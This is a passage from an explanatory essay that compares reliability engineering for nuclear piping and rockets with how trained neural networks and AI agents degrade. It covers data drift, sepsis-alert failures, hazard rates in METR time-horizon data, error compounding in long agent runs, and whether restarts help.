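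Engineers check for this change with the Charpy test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar and a scale shows how much energy the bar absorbed. For many steels, plotting this energy against temperature gives a curve that is high at warm temperatures and much lower at cold ones. The NRC requires piping material to stay on the high, flat part of the curve, called the upper shelf, at all of the system's operating temperatures.

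### Stress corrosion in approved pipes

Around 2000, engineers found stress corrosion cracking in piping for which the NRC had already accepted leak-before-break, including at the leaking weld at Summer. Reactor water was attacking nickel-based welds (Alloys 82 and 182) that joined different kinds of steel. Tension left over from welding drove the cracks, even though normal operating loads were low.

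Sallaberry and colleagues describe two ways such a crack can develop. It may grow quickly through the wall at one place and leak while most of the pipe's circumference is still sound, which is the assumption behind the leak-before-break argument. Or it may first extend so far around the inside that it is already close to its critical length when it penetrates the wall, in which case the pipe could break before anyone has time to respond to a leak.

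The earlier approvals had assumed that no such damage was active in these pipes. The calculations with margins of 10, 2 and 1.4 could still be correct for the crack the engineers had imagined, but they did not cover a long crack hidden inside the wall. In 2007 the NRC revised its procedures to list this form of cracking as active in the affected alloys, and recommended against using Alloys 82 and 182 in new plants of this type. From 2011 its regulations required additional inspections of the welds. Operators have also covered some welds with resistant metal or squeezed the pipe to change the stresses inside it.

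In 2008, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, agreed to develop a computer program called xLPR, short for "extremely low probability of rupture". The older calculation used one imagined crack and fixed safety margins. xLPR simulates a weld's life many times with different values for uncertain quantities such as the stress left by welding. Each run calculates whether cracks start, how they grow, how much they leak and whether the pipe breaks. It can also include inspections, repairs and earthquakes. Because xLPR follows cracks over time, it can estimate the warning period, which the fixed margins leave out.

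In a 2021 study, Sallaberry and colleagues simulated 80 years of operation in a common type of plant with four coolant loops and eight susceptible welds between the reactor vessel and its main pipes. Without inspections or leak detection, one of the hotter outlet welds had about a 1 in 900 chance of rupturing over the 80 years. In every simulated rupture, the leak reached 1 gallon a minute before the weld broke. No cracks started in the cooler inlet welds.

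For the outlet weld, the average time from a leak of 1 gallon a minute to a rupture was between 50 and 60 months. From a leak of 10 gallons a minute, it was still around 30 months, so even instruments ten times less sensitive would typically have left time to act. The shortest averages, 14 months from the smaller leak and 10 months from the larger, came from a test that added fatigue. This result supports the NRC's caution about fatigue, although 10 months would still be ample time to shut down a reactor. Individual cases can be much shorter than the average, however, and people responsible for a pipe need to know about them.

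The simulations produced no undetected ruptures, but with 100,000 independent runs, roughly the number used to simulate how cracks start, that result would still be compatible with a true chance of up to about 3 in 100,000 over 80 years, at 95 per cent confidence. This is about 0.4 in a million a year for one weld, while the study's limit for the whole piping system was one in a million. The analysts therefore also ran about 5,000 simulations of a weld that was already cracked at the start. These runs test the dangerous part of a weld's life more efficiently, and they also produced no rupture before a detectable leak.

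In *Probabilistic Leak-Before-Break Evaluations of Pressurized-Water Reactor Piping Systems* (2021), Sallaberry, Kurth and colleagues extended the analysis to the other approved piping that contained the susceptible alloys. They concluded that this piping also met the limit of one rupture per million reactor-years. A few simulations needed separate explanation, and those for one steam generator weld became important in a later review.

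### Nineteen months, fourteen months and zero

In April 2026 the NRC accepted an EPRI analysis based on xLPR for a new purpose. Plant operators want to use nuclear fuel for longer, but heavily used fuel can break into fragments and disperse if the reactor suddenly loses its coolant. EPRI aims to show that a large break in the main coolant pipes is so unlikely that operators shouldn't have to address fuel dispersal from that cause. Its case depends partly on how much warning time there would be before such a break.

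EPRI measured the time from a leak of 1 gallon a minute to a large loss of coolant, which the program defined as a leak above 5,000 gallons a minute. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026) confirms that every pressurised-water reactor in the United States has an operating limit at 1 gallon a minute. When EPRI ignored leak detection and inspections, 27,000 simulated lives of the reactor outlet weld ended in a large loss of coolant, but none did when it included both safeguards.

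EPRI used the 27,000 simulated accidents to calculate a lower bound of 19 months between the detectable leak and the large loss of coolant. This is a "95/95" bound, meaning 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such accidents would give 19 months or more. Up to 5 per cent could give less, so EPRI also reported the shortest time from detectable leak to rupture in its base cases, which was 14 months. If an operator checks for leaks every day and can shut the plant down within a week, T + R is about eight days, and even the 14-month minimum is more than 50 times as long.

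EPRI also ran sensitivity cases, which test the model with different or more severe assumptions. One case modeled the weld at a steam generator's outlet without the protective layer of resistant metal that most plants have added. In two of the simulated runs for that case, the time between a detectable leak and a large loss of coolant was zero.

The NRC staff accepted the overall result for two reasons. First, the cracks in those runs were deep enough for the required periodic examinations to detect before the pipe broke. Second, only one US plant still had an unprotected weld of this kind, and its operator had to keep inspecting it. In the list that Sallaberry and colleagues compiled for their second study, this plant was unit 1 at North Anna in Virginia.

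That is a reasonable basis for accepting the analysis, but the unprotected weld then needs a different safety argument. Leak detection can't protect against a break that happens without a leak first, so safety depends on how often inspectors examine the weld and how likely they are to find a crack. At Summer, ultrasonic examinations missed shallow cracks that eddy current testing later found. The deep cracks in the two runs should be easier to detect, but an operator would still need evidence that repeated examinations wouldn't all miss the same crack.

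The warning times also depend on the model. In the first 2021 study, the stress left inside the weld was among the inputs that mattered most, and engineers know it only approximately. The assumed rate at which cracks start also matters, but mainly for how often a pipe breaks. When EPRI ignored leak detection and inspections, starting every simulation with a crack raised the calculated chance of rupture nearly a thousandfold. According to Sallaberry and colleagues, starting with a crack does not change the time between a detectable leak and the break.

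Earthquakes need separate treatment because they can break a pipe that was not leaking the day before. The NRC reviewed risk studies of plants with particularly high earthquake hazards. The highest estimates, which do not rely on a leak to give warning, were 8.9 in a million a year for direct failure of the main piping and 12 in a million for failures that began with the pipe's supports. The limit was 10 in a million, but the staff accepted the higher figure because the calculation assumed that a failed support would always break the pipe, which probably overstates the danger.

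### What the method requires

Five conditions have to hold before anyone can set inspection dates from growing damage, whether for a wing, a pipe or, as some might wish, an AI model:

- There is a measurable precursor, such as a crack or a leak.
- A growth law connects the present damage to the time remaining. It must apply to the loads and surroundings that the item will actually meet.
- The critical size is known. For a crack, this means knowing the metal's toughness and the greatest load it will have to bear, including in the cold or during an earthquake.
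- The detector has a margin. It must find damage well before the critical size, and a second check must have a real chance of finding what the first one missed.
- Other failure mechanisms have been excluded, or the operator has a separate defence against them.

Engineers can test the first four conditions directly by growing cracks in samples, breaking the samples, and asking inspectors to find flaws of known size. The exclusions are harder to test because they require evidence that something is not happening. A long record of trouble-free operation helps, but less than it may appear to, because stress corrosion in the nickel welds typically takes many years to start and then grows relatively fast. A plant's early records could therefore show no problems even though its welds were vulnerable.

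## Does a trained neural network wear out?

Reactor water can corrode a weld from the inside for years while the weld still looks sound. A trained network does not deteriorate in this way, because running it reads its weights without changing them. A photograph that produces "dog, 99 per cent" on day one will produce the same answer on day one thousand, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

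A chatbot can answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday even though its network hasn't changed. The network calculates the same probabilities for the next word whenever the input is the same, but the chatbot usually picks the word at random according to those probabilities. The input also includes earlier messages and search results, which may differ from one day to the next.

A neural network can start to fail after working well for years, even if its weights never change. Ordinary software can too, and engineers have studied the problem in software for much longer.

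### Software that fails without ageing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, attributed software failures to design faults, which are present from the start. A program's output can also jump when its input changes only slightly. Failures therefore usually come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. As a result, nobody knows how to give a program the standard safety margin that engineers give a beam when they design it to carry twice the expected load.

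The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows how long such a fault can go unnoticed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. Its navigation units ran almost the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit and the navigation unit shut down.

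The rocket carried a backup navigation unit, but it ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message from the navigation unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. Both navigation units were physically sound when they stopped. A spare protects against a random breakdown in one unit, but two copies of the same program, or of the same network, can fail together on the same input.

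Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. They were wrong about horizontal speed. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It continued for about 40 seconds into the flight because earlier Ariane rockets needed it to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, a feature used once, in 1989. Inspecting used Ariane 4 units would have revealed nothing, since none had deteriorated. The board found that a ground test using simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody had run one.

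A record of success is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and that an assessor knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing at

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 trouble-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in 11. An assessor would have to observe a billion trouble-free hours before the chance of a billion more reached one half, which would take about 114,000 years with one machine. The formula also assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, which was not the case on Ariane 5.

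Neural networks share this problem, and their limits are also harder to find. A programmer can read the Ariane code, find the conversion that failed, and work out its limit, but a network has no such line to check because nobody wrote its rules.

### Slow changes in the world

A fixed model can become less accurate because the cases it receives change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of common cases wrong and 30 per cent of rare ones. If one case in 100 is rare, it makes about 1.3 errors per 100 cases. If one case in five is rare, it makes 6.8, although it would still answer each case as before.

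In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested how often models lose accuracy over time. They used 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times at hospital clinics and two on the weather in Basel. On each dataset they tried penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time training a model on a year of data ending on a random date and testing it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training.

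The models got worse in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen data without abrupt changes. The decline took several forms:

- In gradual cases, the error ratio rose no faster than a straight line, and sometimes fell back for a while.
- In "explosive" cases, a model stayed accurate for a long time and then quickly became much worse. One neural network did this after a good first year, while a linear regression on the same dataset remained accurate.
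- In other cases, the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad results widened.
- Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A network that predicted the weather had a stronger yearly cycle after training on three months of data than after training on a full year.

A maintenance planner would prefer the gradual cases. In the explosive cases, an operator could have seen a year of good results and started testing less often just before the failure. A widening gap might be an early warning, but an operator who tracked only the typical error would miss it.

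Vela and colleagues call the decline "AI aging" and argue that changes in the data cannot fully explain it, because some models stay accurate under the same changes and others do not. Their comparison shows that the choice of model matters. But each model stayed fixed after training, so its error could rise only because the later data differed from its training data. A copy left unused on a disk for three years would be just as inaccurate as the copy in daily use, whereas an unused tyre would be in better condition than one driven on for three years.

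The 91 per cent figure is also hard to apply elsewhere. The study does not state how large an increase counted as degradation or give a separate figure for neural networks. Its networks were simple and predicted a single number, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

Hospital records show a slower decline over a longer period. *Evaluation of domain generalization* examined models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in intensive care patients.

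The study gives an example of 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis. A model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would with patients from that earlier period. A hospital that tested such a model every year would have a good chance of noticing a decline this slow.

### A fast change in 2020

Another sepsis model developed problems within weeks. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely sold alert made by Epic Systems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed this to spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus that did not exist when the developers built the model.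 This explanation would apply to any fixed formula that relied on fever, whether or not it was a neural network.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts week by week. In the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9 or 10 per cent of patients triggered an alert each day. The share was still 9 per cent in the week of the first case, then rose to 11, 15 and 21 per cent over the next three weeks.

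The fall in patient numbers accounts for part of that rise. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, the share would still have risen to 14 per cent. But alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were wrong, so the evidence that accuracy fell comes mainly from the hospital's own judgement.

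Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported that there were too many. If its figures followed the average, a weekly count could have shown the change a week or two sooner.

The alert also missed cases of sepsis, which the nurses' complaints did not reveal. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes an independent test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. The test used admissions from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, so the alert was already missing most cases before the pandemic. An unnecessary alert interrupts a nurse, but a missed case is a hidden failure because it produces no alert. A steady alert rate is therefore no evidence that the model is catching most cases.

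### Networks that keep training

Some developers keep training a network as new data arrives, which researchers call continual learning. The weights then change with use, and damage can accumulate in them.

One result is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which it loses what it learned before. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the loss could be severe. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training that keeps resetting selected parts of the network to fresh starting values. This solved the problem in their tests with labelled data and in a preliminary experiment with reinforcement learning,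 which trains a system through rewards.

Loss of plasticity is the closest thing to wear-out in a neural network. The damage builds up with use, a new network would learn the next task better than the old one, and replacing parts helps. But the damage comes from training, so a network that only answers questions with fixed weights is unaffected.

Researchers have proposed several causes for a network's declining ability to learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on dormant neurons, which produce almost no output whatever the input, and on changes in curvature, which is roughly how quickly the slope of the network's error changes as its weights change. If one of these reliably appeared well before learning suffered, developers could monitor it much as inspectors monitor a crack.

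Repairs can also damage a network. In model editing, engineers alter selected weights to correct a fact, such as the name of a prime minister, without retraining the whole network. Gupta and others reported in 2024 that repeated editing caused gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. The gradual stage could provide some warning, but to plan around it, an engineer would need to know how many more edits the model could take. Extending a straight line through the early losses would overestimate that number, as it did for the fatigue crack.

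### The same name, a different service

People who use a commercial model also depend on the software and computers that run it, which the company can change without renaming the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. A second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes to the company's programming tool in March and April 2026.

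| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| A faulty setting corrupted some output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug affected word selection in Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| The same bug probably affected Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 or 18 |
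| The tool reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These periods include diagnosis and repair, so they are upper limits on how long each fault went unnoticed. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not investigate until late August. By then the routing fault had existed for around three weeks. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

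Anthropic's regular tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which hid the faults much as the shelf's spare screws did.

A workaround had hidden the bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The second, deeper bug in the compiler then began to affect users. The attempted repair had set off a fault that was already there, much as the new flight path did on Ariane 5.

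Chips and memory do wear out physically. A failing chip usually crashes or reports an error, but occasionally it returns a wrong result with no sign of trouble. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it could alter a network's output or damage its stored weights. An operator can still easily restore the network by loading an intact copy of the weights onto a working machine.

### How well the bathtub curve fits

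*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the policy website OECD.AI, applies all three phases of the bathtub curve to AI. It links early failures to flaws in the design or training data, random failures to unexpected inputs, and wear-out to obsolete algorithms or new data that the training did not cover.

The early phase has a counterpart in neural networks, but its cause is different. Burn-in works on pumps because only some of them are defective. Copies of a network are identical, so testing a second copy in the same way will find nothing new. The failure rate falls only if developers correct the faults they find. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly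 twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

A neural network can also have a constant failure rate. If it mislabels one picture in 1,000 and the mix of pictures stays the same, it will make errors at a steady average rate however old it is. But chance only determines which pictures turn up, and every copy of the network will mislabel the same ones. The article's example of a random failure is an Uber self-driving car that struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But according to the article, the developers had not trained the system for jaywalking, which makes this a design fault. An identical backup would probably have failed in the same way.

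Wear-out is only an analogy for a network with fixed weights. The article gives the example, which it describes as "not physical", of a recommendation system that offers an increasingly narrow range of videos because users keep clicking on what it suggests. The analogy fits better if the system retrains on those clicks, because its weights then change with use.

An operator can fix the problem of a worn tyre by fitting a new one of the same design, but installing a fresh copy of an outdated model does not help. There is also no typical age at which to replace a model. The Michigan alert developed problems when a virus arrived, and a copy installed in February 2020 would have had the same problems after about a month.

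Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, also compare drift to ageing, and note that it can be rapid. They treat AI systems as repairable systems that can become "better than new", since developers intend each version to outperform the last. But an operator can't assume that a new version is better. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that a fix must run for a long time without failure before people can be confident in it.

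The OECD.AI article also suggests that an AI system may go through several overlapping bathtub curves. This fits the evidence better than a single curve, because each new version can bring its own early failures. Retraining on a fixed schedule can therefore introduce new failures, as overhauls did at United Airlines. Vela and colleagues report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining, which can make a model forget what it learned.

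## Does an AI agent become likelier to fail the longer it works?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its weights stay fixed while it works, but its context, the text it reads before each step, grows as it adds earlier actions and their results. An early mistake can stay in the context, or in files the agent has changed, and affect its later steps. An agent could therefore become less reliable over a few hours even though its network does not wear out.

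### A half-life in human minutes

Much of the data on this question comes from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task, not how long the agent takes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it has too few valid times and uses an expert's figure instead. Each agent then tries the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The original suite had 170 tasks and the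 expanded one has 228.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. If T₅₀ is the 50 per cent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many small subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

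The formula also predicts T₈₀, the length of task that the agent completes 80 per cent of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should therefore complete 19-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 that Ord considered within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. METR estimated its horizons on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

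A Weibull curve with shape k predicts a ratio of 0.32^(1/k). A ratio of 0.09 gives a shape of about 0.48, so the hazard falls by 30 per cent each time the length doubles. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape below 1 for every model. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had a shape of 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

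### Easy tasks and hard tasks

An agent's failure rate can fall during long tasks even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works, because it may fail the harder tasks early and leave mostly easier ones still running. Similarly, the failure rate in the batch of pumps described earlier fell because the defective ones failed first, although no pump improved.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task. At one hour the agent completes 96 per cent of the easy tasks and 6 per cent of the hard ones, or 51 per cent overall. At two hours the overall rate is still 46 per cent, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is 11 minutes and the 50 per cent horizon is 66 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. Anyone who fitted a Weibull curve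 through those two points would get a shape parameter of 0.62 and might report a falling hazard.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length, (T₅₀/t)^β. Whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two, because the curve compares different tasks, and the first hour of a four-hour task may be nothing like a one-hour task.

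The ratio also depends heavily on the fit. On METR's curve, T₈₀/T₅₀ is always 4^(−1/β) because 80 per cent success means odds of 4 to 1, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. Zhao refitted the curve to tasks that each model had attempted at least twice. The table gives METR's figures and the horizons calculated from Zhao's slopes.

| Model and suite | Fit | T₅₀ (minutes) | T₈₀ (minutes) | Ratio | Weibull shape |
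|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | METR | 59 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | METR | 289 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | Zhao | 132 | 33 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded | Zhao | 294 | 52 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded | Zhao | 664 | 68 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For Opus 4.5, choosing different tasks from the same suite changes the shape from 0.48 to 0.81. How long a task takes people is also a rough guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Within that range, which includes 27 minutes, a small change in success rate can change a horizon a lot.

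The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven models. Yet according to Ord, the length of task that an agent completes 99 per cent of the time is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### Running the same task twice

Zhao got more information from METR's data by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding on two separate runs of a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding on one run of a two-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of hazard either way. In the example above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 46 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task. The mixture of easy and hard tasks does not affect this comparison.

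If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so an agent is as likely to complete two separate one-hour runs as a single task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long as one run.

For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, Zhao estimated a multiple of about 1.35 (95 per cent interval 1.12 to 1.73), which corresponds to a shape of about 2.3 and a rising hazard. The four other leading models on that suite also had intervals entirely below 2. These estimates use only runs launched at different times, because a shared computer fault might cause runs launched together to fail together. No model on either suite had an interval entirely above 2, which would have indicated a falling hazard.

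The multiples are low because repeated runs tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian report that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas about 60 per cent would be expected if the runs were independent and succeeded at METR's fitted rates.

Zhao's result is weaker than it appears because difficulty could grow faster than human time. An agent might find a four-hour task more than four times as hard as a one-hour task from the first minute, and METR's data are consistent with both this and a hazard that rises as the agent works. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. When Zhao used only the tasks in the expanded suite with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics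 and coding, although Zhao reports checking it personally.

METR's data are therefore consistent with either a constant or a rising hazard, and provide no good evidence of a falling one. Choosing between them requires records of what happens during a run.

### Errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task made of easy steps. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without working anything out first.

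All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent a turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier error did not count again.

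To test whether the growing length of the context caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does have an effect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

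However, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, in what is called "thinking" mode, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This is encouraging for newer systems, but the researchers tested GPT-5 and other leading thinking models only on how many additions they could do in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Because the test had only one turn, it does not show whether these models' past errors would affect later turns.

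The hazard can also differ between tasks within the same job. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records in each of 20 runs. The model had to count the records, do a small sum for each, and flag any it had seen before. The hazard of an error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the run to 0.011 in the second. Errors in the sums rose little if at all, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

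Part of the increase came from harder questions, because duplicates from 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only late in a run. The model did no worse in the second half on duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,740 new records as duplicates after the halfway point, compared with 1 of 3,860 before it. This happened even though the context was never more than 60 per cent full.

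When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In another test, Serval secretly added ten to the count once, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs, making every later line wrong.

Agents on more realistic tasks correct some of their mistakes, whereas in the constant-hazard model the first error ends the run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57 per cent of later errors, and from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type. These agents may be better at recovery than most, since the figures include only those that had recovered once.

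### Breakdowns in long runs

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting prices, was simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule. The models rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear link to when the context filled up, so an operator could not use a full context as a warning sign.

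A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each running one machine. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same kind of business, such tests judge agents mainly by their accumulated financial results, which makes it hard to tell why an agent succeeded or failed. A better final balance could come from fewer breakdowns or from higher profits between them. To estimate a hazard rate, researchers would need to know the step at which each run went wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a step-by-step hazard model to agents over 20 steps, but it models when an agent decides to make a claim and end the episode, which need not be an error.

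No single pattern fits all this evidence. The risk of a new error at each step clearly rises for some models that answer without thinking and whose input includes their own earlier mistakes. For thinking models on long practical tasks, it is still reasonable to start by assuming that this risk stays constant, though it may rise.

### Whether a restart helps

A forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues against dividing a long plan between several agents, on the grounds that the hazard falls during a task and each fresh agent would start again at the high early rate. But if the curve falls because it combines easy and hard tasks, the low hazard is due to the easy tasks, and a fresh agent working on one of them would face the same low hazard.

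The same mixture makes restarting after a failure less useful. In the earlier example, an agent completes 51 per cent of one-hour tasks. If it fails one, that task is probably hard, and a new attempt succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A restarted agent has the same weights, so it is more like the identical backup unit on Ariane 5 than a new tyre.

Restarting an agent can help when the problem is in its context. Sinha and colleagues improved Gemma3 12B's accuracy by showing it only the most recent turns, which removed many of its old mistakes from the context. This worked because the model needed only the latest total to continue. Most jobs depend on more of their history, and a fresh agent also loses anything useful that the old one had learned. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed agents that had failed a task and then succeeded on a retry. With plain retries, the agent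 succeeded again on its third attempt in 43 per cent of these cases, compared with 67 per cent when it kept a lesson from its mistake.

Damage outside the agent also survives a restart. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, clearing its context does not restore the file and may erase the only record that the file is missing. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this by changing the agent's record and its surroundings separately. It also describes Gumaan's tests on small models, where deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context did not raise the success rate. The models repeated the failed call more often under this treatment than under any other.

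Serval's count could be corrected without a restart. When each new message included the correct number, the model returned to that number within two steps in all 20 runs. The correction came from a program that already had the right answer, so an operator who wants to do the same needs a record of the job that does not depend on the agent.

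## What happens to a network as its inputs move away from its training data?

Most changes in a network's inputs come from outside, such as a new camera, bad weather or a power cut, though an agent that rereads its own mistakes helps to degrade its own inputs. Under outside changes, a network's average accuracy often falls gradually, while its individual errors appear without warning.

### Smooth averages and sudden errors

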